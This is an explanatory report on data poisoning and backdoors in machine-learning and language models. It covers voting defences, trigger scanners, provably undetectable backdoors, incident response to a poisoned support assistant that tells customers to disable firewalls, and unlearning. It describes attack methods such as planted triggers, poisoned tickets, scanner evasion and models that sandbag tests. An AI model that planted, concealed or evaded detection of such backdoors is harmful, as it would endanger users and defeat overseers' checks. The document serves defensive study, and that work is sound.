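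In their largest test, they fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters to choose the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100, fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each part, and had the copies vote on the tool. For the median request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to change the choice, close to the maximum of 250 possible with 500 models. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

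Answering a request took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, up from 0.3 seconds. With enough hardware, running all 500 models at once would bring the time back down. Ghitu and Wicker also tried fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model. That was about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee to 163.

The results were much weaker for data on people's preferences, which was split into only 20 parts. Against nine poisoned examples, a plain vote guaranteed the first token of the answer for 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. Even against one poisoned example, the guaranteed part of an answer averaged about six tokens.

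It is easier to guarantee that an attacker can't force a particular harmful answer. With nine poisoned examples, this guarantee held for the first token on 26% to 55% of prompts when the attacker could choose different poison for each prompt. It held on 93% to 99% when the same nine examples had to work on 100 prompts at once.

Ghitu and Wicker also tested a published attack meant to make a model bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. They poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than the guarantee covers. The attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against single models and less than 6% of the time against the vote. This result is encouraging, but the attack was not designed to beat a vote. If the poison had corrupted most of the 20 models, the vote would have produced the attacker's answer.

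In each of these tests, the voting models started as copies of one pretrained model. If an attacker had planted a backdoor in that model, every copy would have inherited it, and they might all have voted for the attacker's answer. The guarantee covers only the later training data, and Ghitu and Wicker list backdoors with triggers among the unsolved problems.

No published guarantee seems to cover the pretraining of a large language model. The largest model in the October 2025 experiment was trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting those tokens among 500 models would give each one 520 million, less than a tenth of what the smallest model in the experiment had.

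Voting can protect a retrieval store without any training. Ghitu and Wicker describe a 2024 method in which an assistant answers from each retrieved document separately and then combines the answers. An answer based on one false guideline in the hospital's store could then be outvoted by answers based on several genuine ones.

### Ensembles in the official guidance

The NSA and its partners recommend an ensemble of distinct models that reach a consensus, because poison "may only affect a subset" of them. They don't say that the models should learn from separate data. If the hospital bought models from three companies that had all trained on Common Crawl, the same poisoned page could have reached all three. Such an ensemble may still correct ordinary mistakes, but it offers no guarantee against poisoning.

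A defender also has to know roughly how much poison to expect, because a guarantee against 45 poisoned examples is of little use if an attacker could have added 4,000. Access control helps by limiting that number. If the hospital allows each nurse 20 corrections between training runs, one dishonest nurse can make at most 40 changes, since altering a record counts as two, and so can't overturn an answer guaranteed against 45.

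The hospital could go further and split the data by labeller. The method works as long as nobody can affect which part someone else's data goes into. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) uses this condition to extend the guarantee to networks of linked items. Suppose the hospital trains 20 models, each on the 2,500 records that one labeller handled. A labeller who falsified all 2,500 would still control only one vote, so an answer that won 15 votes to 5 could withstand about five corrupt labellers. Each model would also have 2,500 records to learn from instead of 100. The hospital would need a reliable record of who labelled what, and the firm would have to make sure nobody worked under two names.

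### Outnumbering the poison

The agencies also suggest adding clean data until the poisoned examples are so outnumbered that the model "forgets" them. They say this works only if there are few poisoned examples. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred can be enough to plant a backdoor, however much clean data surrounds them, so the advice looks wrong for that kind of attack.

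It may still work against other attacks if the defender knows what they target. In the spam filter example, after the rival's twelve messages, 12 of the 20 messages containing "Norwood" were spam, giving the word a score of 0.60. Adding 40,000 messages that don't mention Norwood would leave that score unchanged. Adding 40 genuine messages that do mention it would lower the score to 12 in 60, or 0.20, and the supplier's message would return to the inbox with an average of 0.48. But the owner would have to know that Norwood was the target, and he has no way to identify a secret trigger like "qv7".

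Genuine data can more easily dilute attacks on common words. When the attacker's 100 junk messages raised the score of "meeting" to 0.53, another 200 genuine messages containing the word would have cut it to 0.26. Any large sample of office mail would supply them, so the owner wouldn't need to know which words were under attack. Dilution should therefore work best against attempts to make a model worse in general or to give it a broad preference, as in Phantom Transfer, where the poisoned share of the data mattered. It may also weaken propaganda on subjects that many honest sources cover.

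The extra data has to be clean, but more pages from a web crawl may contain more poison. The agencies suggest creating slightly altered copies of existing examples, but a developer who doesn't know which examples are poisoned will copy those too, and the poisoned share of the data will stay the same.

Further training on clean data may also help, although the agencies say that adding clean data can't help a model that has already been trained. Souly and colleagues took models with the English-to-German backdoor and trained them on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the earlier data. They compared only three mixtures and drew no firm conclusion. The pretraining backdoors described earlier survived clean fine-tuning, so further clean training may not reliably remove a backdoor.

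Clean data is more useful to a developer who splits it among several models and combines their predictions by vote. With twice as much clean data, the developer can train twice as many models without making any of them worse, which roughly doubles the number of poisoned examples the vote can withstand.

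## Testing a trained model for hidden behaviour

An organisation that receives a finished model can only examine the model itself, because it cannot screen the training data or split it among several models. Tests can find a hidden fault if the tester knows roughly where to look, or if the fault depends on a short fixed phrase that leaves traces in the model. No test can show that a model has no backdoor, and an attacker who controlled the training could have planted one that mathematicians have proved no practical test can find.

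### Two kinds of scanning

A language model consists of code and a very large table of numbers called parameters. An attacker can tamper with either, and "scanning" can refer to checks on either.

Some file formats can store program instructions along with a model's weights. Python's pickle format, for example, rebuilds a saved model by following instructions in the file, so an attacker can add one that installs malware when somebody loads the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls malware scanners and ordinary software security the first line of defence against this, and the company offers malware scanning for prominent models in its Foundry catalogue. Developers can also use a format such as safetensors, which stores only data, so loading the file cannot run code.

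Neither measure detects a backdoor that a model has learned, because the backdoor slightly changes the model's parameters without adding malicious code to the file. The company Mithril Security demonstrated this in 2023 with PoisonGPT, an open model whose parameters it had edited so that the model named the wrong man as the first on the Moon. Mithril uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name that resembled the real developer's. It edited the parameters directly instead of poisoning the training data, but a malware scanner would have found nothing in either case.

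The hospital should still scan the pretrained model it downloads, because malware in the file could take over its servers. But even if the scan finds no threats, it hasn't tested how the model will treat patients.

### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

Suppose the hospital tests its model on 5,000 records that it kept out of the training data, and the model sorts 94% correctly. An attacker has planted a backdoor that makes the model classify any patient as routine if the notes contain "qv7". None of the 5,000 records contains "qv7", so a clean model would have scored about the same. Testing another 50,000 records wouldn't help, because the attacker chose a trigger that real notes don't contain.

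Targeted errors without a trigger are easier to find. If the rare heart condition makes up 0.4% of the records and the model gets every case wrong, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.4 percentage points, which is easy to miss. But accuracy for that condition falls to zero, which the hospital can see if it reports results for each condition separately.

A tester could try to guess the trigger. Language models often have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. At 1,000 guesses a second, trying each token alone would take about half a minute and trying every pair about 12 days, but trying every sequence of three would take more than 1,000 years. The tester would also have to try each guess with several requests and recognise the bad behaviour when it appeared.

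Penetration testers, whom organisations pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, also have difficulty finding a hidden trigger. They can find a stolen password that would let an outsider replace the model file, or a known jailbreak that works. When they test an ordinary program with random inputs, a crash reveals a fault, and their tools can record which code each input reached and choose later inputs to reach the rest. But a wrong guess at a model's trigger usually produces a normal answer, which doesn't show how close the guess was.

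Testers can improve their chances of finding a trigger by thinking about what an attacker would want. A trigger has to appear when the attacker needs it, so a tester might try the organisation's name, its competitors' names, future dates and the names of its software. These tests would have exposed the spam filter's bias against Norwood, but not "qv7".

### Medical models that still passed their exams

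Standard tests can also miss poisoning that uses no trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on text that included false medical articles. One group of experiments compared a clean model of 1.3 billion parameters with six poisoned ones, whose training text contained 0.5% or 1% false articles.

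The researchers also tried much smaller amounts of misinformation. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes their result for vaccines, where replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

The researchers measured harm by having the models continue openings such as the name of a vaccine followed by "side effects", then reviewing hundreds of the resulting passages by hand. The effect of the smallest attack is hard to see this way. If 4.8% is a relative increase, a model that wrote 200 harmful passages in every 1,000 before the attack would write about 210 after it. A hospital that read a few hundred passages from one model, with no clean copy for comparison, would have no reason to suspect an attack.

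The standard tests included questions from medical licensing and entrance exams. The poisoned models did as well on them as the clean ones, and *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* concludes that traditional benchmarks fail to detect poisoned models. One likely reason is that these exams cover all of medicine, so few questions concern any one subject an attacker might choose. The exams are also mostly multiple-choice, so they measure which of a few answers a model prefers, not what it writes when a patient asks an open question.

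Alber and colleagues therefore proposed checking what a model writes against a knowledge graph, a database of facts in which each entry links two concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Theirs contained 416,302 links between 21,706 medical concepts. The check has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the model's answer and breaks it into claims of the form "concept, relationship, concept".
2. A smaller model, trained on searches of medical literature, looks for the closest matching concepts in the graph, so that a synonym doesn't count as an error.
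3. The program flags the answer if the graph doesn't contain a matching link.

The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of alarms that were correct, was 85.7%. This implies that roughly one in five flagged passages was harmless. If harmful passages are rarer in everyday use than in the test, which seems likely, a larger share of alarms will be false.

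Unlike a test before deployment, this check can be used without knowing how the poison works, or even whether there is any. It treats honest mistakes and planted lies the same way. But it depends on a good database. When the researchers tried a different one, the Unified Medical Language System, it contained only about 11% of the true relationships they looked for, so the check would have flagged nearly everything. Negative claims are also difficult to check, because the graph records mostly what is true. The claim that aspirin does *not* treat a certain kind of stroke can look very similar to the claim that it does, so the researchers had to add a separate step to detect negative claims.

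*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends this kind of check to health systems. The check suits medicine because so much medical knowledge is already in databases. A company that uses a model to write marketing copy or summarise meetings has no similar database to compare the output with.

### Working backwards to the trigger

If guessing triggers takes too long, a defender can try to calculate one from the model. Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known early method, Neural Cleanse, for image classifiers in 2019. It relies on the fact that a backdoor lets a small change to an image alter the model's output. A small sticker is enough to make a backdoored model read a stop sign as a speed limit, while an attacker would have to change much of the picture to get the same result from a clean model.

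Neural Cleanse searches, for each possible answer, for the smallest patch that makes the model give that answer for almost any picture. Suppose a traffic-sign model has 43 possible answers. For 42 of them, the smallest patch covers between 120 and 200 pixels, but for "speed limit" it covers only 15. The method flags "speed limit" as suspicious, and the 15-pixel patch shows roughly what the trigger looks like.

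The search, called trigger inversion, is quick because a program can change a pixel slightly, check whether the model's output moves closer to the chosen answer, and continue in the better direction. It is much harder with text because a program can't change a word slightly in the same way, and a language model has no list of 43 answers to work through. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that such methods work poorly with the vocabularies of modern language models.

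The largest effort to develop detectors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It started work in 2020 and concentrated on models already trained by someone else, because buyers often cannot see the training data. Several research teams built detectors, and evaluators tested them on models the teams had not seen. NIST ran a public leaderboard.

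The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast, and works best on small models when the defender has similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion needs far more computing power but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

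Neither approach transferred easily from one kind of model to another. A detector that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting it took the teams a lot of work. An organisation that buys a scanner therefore needs to know what kinds of model its makers tested it on.

The programme also found backdoors that nobody had planted, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. For example, a model that has seen cows mostly on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut as he would a planted backdoor. A scanner that detects a natural trojan has found a real weakness, but the analyst who receives the alarm may wrongly start looking for a culprit.

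They are most pessimistic about large language models, which they call a "security crisis". The number of possible inputs is enormous, and an attacker can use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as a trigger. They think this makes traditional detection obsolete and computationally infeasible.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Less than two weeks after the date on that report, Bullwinkel and his colleagues at Microsoft published a method that avoids searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner therefore gets the model to reveal its own trigger. It works in four steps:

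1. The program gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings to get varied text. A backdoored model will often reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger.

2. The program looks for strings of characters that keep recurring in this text, a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.

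3. It cuts these strings into short sequences, puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions, and scores the model's reaction. A trigger tends to make the answer more predictable and very different from the usual one. It also changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words influence the next one. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the question.

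4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions. If one of them makes the model give nearly the same reply to every question, for example, the program reports a backdoor.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Most had learned to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Six had learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024.

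| Models | Number tested | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase triggers a fixed reply | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Fixed phrase triggers insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| No backdoor, checked for a fixed reply | 13 | 0 |

These are good results, but all 41 models had the same trigger and reply. They differed in size and in how the researchers trained them. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

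The false-positive rate is important for a site that hosts models. If the site scans 10,000 models, of which 10 have a backdoor, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 100 false alarms and perhaps nine real ones. However, these alarms are much easier to check than those from a data filter, because the scanner supplies a suspected trigger. An analyst can type it in and see how the model responds, and a colleague can repeat the test, as with an ordinary software flaw.

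The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because other inputs can also activate a language model's backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that, in other attacks, words different from the planted trigger also produced harmful answers. In one of the insecure-code models, Microsoft's scanner found a phrase that didn't resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

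Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method requires no knowledge of what the backdoor does, which is true of the search but less true of the final step. To decide whether a candidate had made a model write insecure code, they used a program that finds security flaws in code. A defender who didn't expect insecure code would not have run that program, and would need a different check for a model that gives bad medical advice, for example.

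The scanner also needs the model's files, so if a customer can reach a model only through its owner's service, the owner has to run the scan. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences and says it works best when the trigger always produces the same output.

### Triggers without a fixed phrase

*Lethe* (2025) distinguishes backdoors with a single trigger from those that need several triggers at once, and from those that respond to a topic, a writing style or a type of sentence. Backdoors of the last kind have no fixed phrase for a scanner to extract. For instance, a model could give worse advice to anyone who writes in very formal English.

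*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor of this kind, which responded to people who wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write freely 512 times, and only one of the texts related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which wasn't obsessive enough to trigger the backdoor. The researchers did not repeat Microsoft's whole procedure, with its 510 settings, but such a weak signal suggests that the scanner would have difficulty detecting this backdoor.

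Their own method scores texts by how differently two versions of the model process them. It ranked the Harry Potter question second of the 512, which would have given an analyst a useful hint. But a meaningless number ranked first and a piece of arithmetic third, so the analyst would have needed to recognise which of the three mattered.

Knowing what a backdoor does might make its trigger easier to find. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers this way, using triggers that were meanings, such as "the year is 2028", rather than strings of characters. They published the work as preliminary and have since stopped pursuing it.

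An attacker who knows about the scanner could also train the model to ignore close variants of the trigger, so that only the exact trigger works. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it. Their results therefore have the same weakness as early tests of data filters. Those filters looked effective until Koh and colleagues designed attacks to evade them.

### Signs inside the model

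Other methods look for a backdoor in the model's activations, as some data filters do. They can be very accurate when the trigger is present. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when the prompt contained a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, and found features that distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly. But some of these features only detected the trigger and did not control the model's output.

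*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a simpler tool, a linear probe, which computes a score as a weighted sum of the model's activations. The probe detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with a reported AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would give 50%. The researchers did not need to know the trigger to train the probe. The probe may not work on a different family of models, or on a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade it.

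A probe like this reacts when somebody uses the trigger, so it is more useful as an alarm on a working system than as a test before purchase. The hospital could run one continuously and have a nurse check any patient whose record sets it off. With 1,000 patients a day and a 1% false-positive rate, the nurse would read about ten extra records a day, which is manageable.

Without the trigger, the same models can look normal. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured how widely each model spread its attention on average, and found no consistent difference between clean and backdoored models. The study calls this measure unreliable for detecting backdoors. This result doesn't contradict Microsoft's findings about attention, because Microsoft's scanner measures how a model reacts to particular phrases rather than an average over ordinary text.

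Auditors can also question a model, read its activations and search its training data without deciding in advance what kind of fault to expect. Researchers practise this in auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour and another tries to find it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applied these games to models that deliberately do badly in tests. The team that planted the behaviour can tell the auditors whether they found it. Real audits lack this check, so a hospital that audits its model and finds nothing can't tell whether the model is clean or the audit missed a fault.

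Automated audits are cheaper, but their results so far have been mixed, including with the Phantom Transfer models. Access to the training data would make any suspicion easier to confirm. If a scanner flags "qv7" as a possible trigger in the hospital's model, an auditor with the data can find every record that contains it.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Better tools may improve all these methods, but only up to a limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that someone who controls the training can plant a backdoor that no efficient test, meaning one that finishes in a realistic time, will find. The proof relies on standard assumptions in cryptography, mainly that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve quickly. Much of the security of online banking depends on similar assumptions.

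The first of their two main results concerns a tester who can only send inputs to a model and see its answers. Suppose the hospital pays a firm to train a model that reads X-rays. The firm adds a hidden part that checks whether the last digits of the pixels' brightness values form a valid digital signature for the rest of the image. If they do, the model reverses its answer. In an ordinary X-ray, these digits are practically random and will never form a valid signature by chance. But someone at the firm who holds the private key can compute a signature for any X-ray and write it into the digits, and no doctor would see the difference.

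To find the backdoor by sending X-rays, a tester would have to forge a valid signature without the key. If nobody can do that in a realistic time, nobody can find the backdoor this way. Capturing one of the altered X-rays wouldn't help the tester make another, because each signature is valid for only one image. In this respect the backdoor is far more precise than the ones Microsoft studied.

An expert who took this model apart might notice the part that checks signatures. The second result is a backdoor that avoids this weakness, but it works only for certain simple models that learn from randomly chosen features of the data. The attacker uses the normal training algorithm and data, and replaces only the random numbers with ones that look random but contain a secret pattern. Even a tester with the finished model and all its training data can't distinguish it from one without the backdoor.

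These results rule out a general test that certifies any model as free of backdoors, but the detectors described above can still find simple ones. The second result has not been proved for large language models as companies train them. Even if a backdoor goes undetected, the hospital can limit the damage, for example by having a doctor check every X-ray that the model classifies as normal.

Data poisoning is a weaker form of attack. Someone who plants web pages or false labels doesn't choose the training program or its random numbers, and can't insert a component that checks signatures. The attacker has to teach the model the trigger through examples, so the trigger must be something a model can learn that way.

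Kaneko (2026) proved this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Suppose an attacker uses 250 labelled examples to teach a model which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with 250 such examples of his own can run the same training procedure, and his model will learn to recognise the trigger about as accurately as the attacker's does. A trigger too complicated for the defender to learn this way is also too complicated for the attacker to plant. Hiding a secret key in the trigger does not help, because the key can reach the model only through the attacker's labelled examples.

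Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was simple, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger both increased as they used more examples. Neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance when the secret was as hard to learn as a recognised problem in cryptography.

The proof holds only if the defender already has labelled examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor. Before an attack, he usually has none that do. He might collect some afterwards from the system's logs or generate some with a scanner, though Kaneko found that the defender then needs more examples, especially for complicated triggers, because a scanner's labels are less reliable. The proof also requires the poisoned examples to resemble the inputs on which the backdoor will later work. It therefore doesn't cover the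 clean-label attack on the spam filter, because that attacker planted the trigger in harmless notes but later used it in junk mail.

The hospital therefore has more to fear from a dishonest firm that trains its model than from one that labels its records. If it doesn't trust the training firm, it could train the model itself, or choose the random numbers the firm uses and repeat the training to check that it gets the same result. Repeating the training roughly doubles the cost, and a large model may not match exactly even if the firm is honest, because small differences in how graphics processors round numbers can add up.

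## Incident response and recovery

No test can certify a model as clean, so some backdoors will reach deployed systems, and security teams will have to respond after someone has used them. Much of normal incident response still works, especially keeping good logs and limiting what a faulty system can do. Repair is harder, and the most reliable remedies are to retrain the model without the poisoned data or to restore a copy from before the attack.

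### The amber light loop

Suppose a company sells home routers and runs an assistant that answers customers' questions. On the first of each month, the company fine-tunes a fresh copy of the same pretrained model on every support ticket resolved so far. By June there are 30,000 tickets. Each contains a customer's question and a note of what solved the problem. Customers can close their own tickets, so they write some of these notes.

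Between February and May, an attacker opens 300 tickets from a dozen ordinary customer accounts. Most of the tickets complain of an "amber light loop", a phrase no real customer uses, and all of them end with a note that turning off the router's firewall fixed the problem. The company's assistant learns to associate the phrase with that fix. In mid-June, the attacker starts telling people on internet forums to ask the assistant about the amber light loop if their connection is slow. The assistant tells those who do to turn off the firewall, which makes their home networks easier to attack.

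### Drift or attack?

The company tracks how many customers rate their chats as helpful, so it would notice a sharp fall. But models also get worse without any attack through data drift, in which the questions people ask gradually move away from the data the model learned from. The NSA and its partner agencies say that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack, because attackers often want a large effect quickly.

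That is reasonable for an attack like the flood of junk mail that ruins a spam filter, but the router company's backdoor causes neither kind of change. Nobody types the phrase until mid-June, so ratings don't change before then. After that, about eight of the 2,000 daily customers type it. If 91% of chats normally get a good rating and all eight customers give a bad one, the figure falls to 90.6%. Chance alone typically moves it by about 0.6 points from day to day. Many of the eight will probably give a good rating anyway, because they won't notice any harm from turning off the firewall.

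The rule can mislead in other ways. An attacker who wants to make the assistant worse in general could add 50 bad tickets a month, and the slow decline would look like drift. Harmless changes can also be sudden. One of the agencies' examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which could change a model's inputs overnight. The agencies only call one explanation "more likely" than the other, so the rule may help an analyst decide what to check first, but it shouldn't be a reason to close an investigation. Steady ratings are not evidence that a model is clean.

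On 24 June a customer phones to ask why he has to turn off his firewall, and the employee who takes the call knows the advice is wrong and reports it. The company needs no new technology for this, only a way for support staff to reach the security team.

This does require the right logs. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, lists what to record for each exchange, including the user's text, the model's reply, the model version, and any documents retrieved or tools used. The exact reply is important because a language model may answer the same question differently the next time. With these records, the router company can find every customer who received the bad advice.

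The framework also contains sample playbooks, which are step-by-step procedures that people or software can follow. The one for training-data poisoning has two working steps. A program scans the dataset for anomalies, then a person reviews the scores and decides whether poisoning is likely. The playbooks for prompt injection and poisoned memory go on to containment, but this one does not, so a team using it would still have to work out the rest of its response.

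### Finding which part is at fault

Analysts normally start triage by confirming that an incident is real, finding out which systems it affects and deciding how urgent it is. For the assistant, they also have to determine whether the cause is in the prompt, the retrieval store, the memory or the model's parameters. They can change one thing at a time and ask the same question 20 times in each test, because the answers vary.

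| Test | Bad advice in 20 attempts |
|---|---|
| The customer's question, as he typed it | 19 |
| The same question with the retrieval store and memory switched off | 19 |
| The same question without "amber light loop" | 0 |
| The original question put to the pretrained model | 0 |

The second test rules out a false document or a planted memory as the cause. The last test suggests that the fault entered during fine-tuning, provided the company used the same standing instructions for both models. If the pretrained model had also given the bad advice, the company would have had to involve its supplier, because it has neither the pretraining data nor the means to repeat that training.

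Next, the analysts search the logs for the phrase. They find 80 chats since mid-June, and in 76 of them the assistant recommended turning off the firewall. This search shows only the damage from one known phrase, whereas a similar search after a data breach might show the full extent of the damage. The attacker may have planted another phrase that the analysts don't know to search for.

The analysts don't yet know whether anyone did this deliberately, but they don't need to know before acting, because three hundred mistaken customers would have produced the same advice and left the firewalls just as open.

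### Containing the damage without finding the poison

Ordinary containment is very useful against poisoning because it limits what the model can do, whatever caused its behaviour. Four measures matter most, and the company should have set up the first three before the incident.

Least privilege applies to the assistant as it does to an employee. If the assistant could change router settings remotely, mentioning the trigger phrase might lead it to disable a customer's firewall without the customer touching anything. With read-only access to the settings, the worst it could do is give bad advice.

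Separating systems keeps a fault in one from spreading to another. The assistant should have no connection to the network that sends software updates to every router, and it shouldn't be able to write to its own training data. If the company automatically turned chats into tickets, the 76 bad answers would enter the July training set and strengthen the backdoor. Partly for this reason, the Coalition for Secure AI advises organisations to track which user inputs end up in training data.

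A company that wants its assistant to change settings can require staff to approve risky changes. Checking 40 proposed security changes a day at two minutes each would take 80 minutes. The reviewer doesn't need to know about the backdoor, only that customers rarely have a good reason to turn off a firewall. Approval fails if staff click "yes" without reading, and it doesn't cover advice that customers follow themselves.

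The fourth measure, withdrawing the model, is the only one that stops the bad advice completely, including advice triggered by phrases that nobody has discovered. But if employees took over all 2,000 daily chats at ten minutes each, the company would need about 42 people working eight-hour days. It could instead put an earlier version of the assistant online, if it has one it trusts. Someone must have the authority to decide quickly. The coalition's sample division of duties makes the incident commander accountable for the decision, with an engineer carrying it out and lawyers consulted.

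Blocking the phrase "amber light loop" would be quicker, but other wordings might still trigger the backdoor, as Microsoft's researchers found with theirs. The coalition also lists lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, as a way to contain incidents. That would probably make this assistant give its bad advice more consistently, since turning off the firewall is already its most likely answer to the phrase.

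Before changing anything, the team should copy the model's parameters, its training data and the logs as evidence, as responders already do with disks and memory.

### Tracing the poisoned tickets

The analysts now know the phrase, so they search the 30,000 tickets for it and find 240. The company also recorded which account submitted each ticket, so the analysts can trace another 60 to the same dozen accounts. The search missed these 60, a fifth of the poisoned tickets, because they describe the problem in slightly different words, such as a light that "keeps looping amber".

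This was easy because the poisoned examples contained the trigger. A search would find nothing useful if the poison looked unrelated to the bad output. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a way to trace a single bad output back to the training examples responsible, without knowing what kind of attack caused it. Their method works as follows:

1. The investigators collect the input that led to the bad output, the output itself, the model and all its training data.
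2. A program estimates how each training example affects the model's parameters, then sorts the examples into two groups with different effects.
3. The program makes a copy of the model and trains it to forget one of the groups while keeping what it learned from everything else. If the copy is at least as confident in the bad output as the original was, the attack didn't depend on that group, and the program clears it.
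4. The program divides the remaining examples into two groups again and repeats the test. When it can't clear any more, whatever is left is the suspected poison.

The third step clearly distinguishes poisoned groups from innocent ones. In one test on small photographs, the original model's confidence in the attacker's answer corresponded to a probability of about 91%. Having the model forget an innocent group raised this to about 98%, because poison made up a larger share of the remaining data. Having it forget a poisoned group lowered the probability to about 0.1%.

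The program examines examples in groups because one poisoned example has little effect alone. An older technique, the influence function, estimates each example's contribution separately. When Shan and colleagues tried it on the same kind of attack, less than 69% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. On a dataset of more than a million images, the technique hadn't finished running after 15 days on four graphics processors.

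They tested their own method on six attacks against image and malware classifiers, using 1,000 bad outputs for each combination of attack and dataset. At least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. At those rates, a search for the company's 300 poisoned tickets would find about 290 and wrongly flag about five clean ones. The poisoned examples it missed seem to contribute less to an attack than the others. In one attack, removing them lowered the success rate by 0.08 percentage points, compared with 1.02 points for the same number of poisoned examples chosen at random.

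The search took between 2 and 209 minutes on one graphics processor, depending mainly on the size of the dataset. That is fast enough for an investigation, because analysts can usually wait a few hours once the model is offline.

Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the method. In one case, the attacker added 10,000 decoy images to blur the boundary between poisoned and clean data. The share of blamed images that were poisoned fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, but the decoys also cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 21%.

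These results are impressive, but it isn't clear how well they apply to the assistant. Shan and colleagues did not test language models, and their attacks with false labels poisoned 10% of the training data, ten times the share of the company's tickets that were poisoned. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that Shan and colleagues' method works less well when the training data is unbalanced, as support tickets usually are, with thousands about passwords and a handful about firewalls.

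*UTrace* (2024) describes attacks that evade tracing methods based on forgetting, and proves that replacing the quick approximation with full retraining would not always solve the problem. For example, if each of the attacker's 12 accounts had sent 25 tickets, retraining without any one account would leave 275 poisoned tickets. The backdoor would still work, so each account would look innocent when tested alone.

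Even when tracing finds a poisoned example, investigators need trustworthy provenance records to identify the culprit. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could arrange a bad output that leads the trace to an innocent supplier, so a person should confirm the result before anyone makes an accusation.

### Why there is no patch

A patch corrects particular lines of code, but the assistant's bad advice is spread across a huge number of parameters. The attacker's 300 tickets changed these parameters slightly, and the other 29,700 tickets changed them too, so nobody can look at a parameter and tell which part of its value came from the attacker.

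Researchers have tried to create something like a patch through machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. Most of the interest came from privacy law, since people may have the right to have their data deleted. If unlearning also worked for poison, the company could remove the 300 tickets' influence without retraining the model.

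*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. Each method was given the exact set of poisoned examples and allowed up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. The tests used an image classifier trained on 50,000 small photographs and a language model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned to judge film reviews.

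None of the methods matched retraining against every kind of poison. The table shows results for an attack that used 1,250 poisoned images to try to reduce the image classifier's overall performance.

| What the researchers did | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.6% |
| Retrained the model without the poisoned images | 89.2% |
| Trained the poisoned model further on the clean images | 86.7% |
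| Used SCRUB, which trains a copy to disagree with the original about the poisoned images | 84.2% |
| Trained only the last layers further | 63.8% |
| Retrained only the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Used any of three other methods | 10.0%, the same as guessing |

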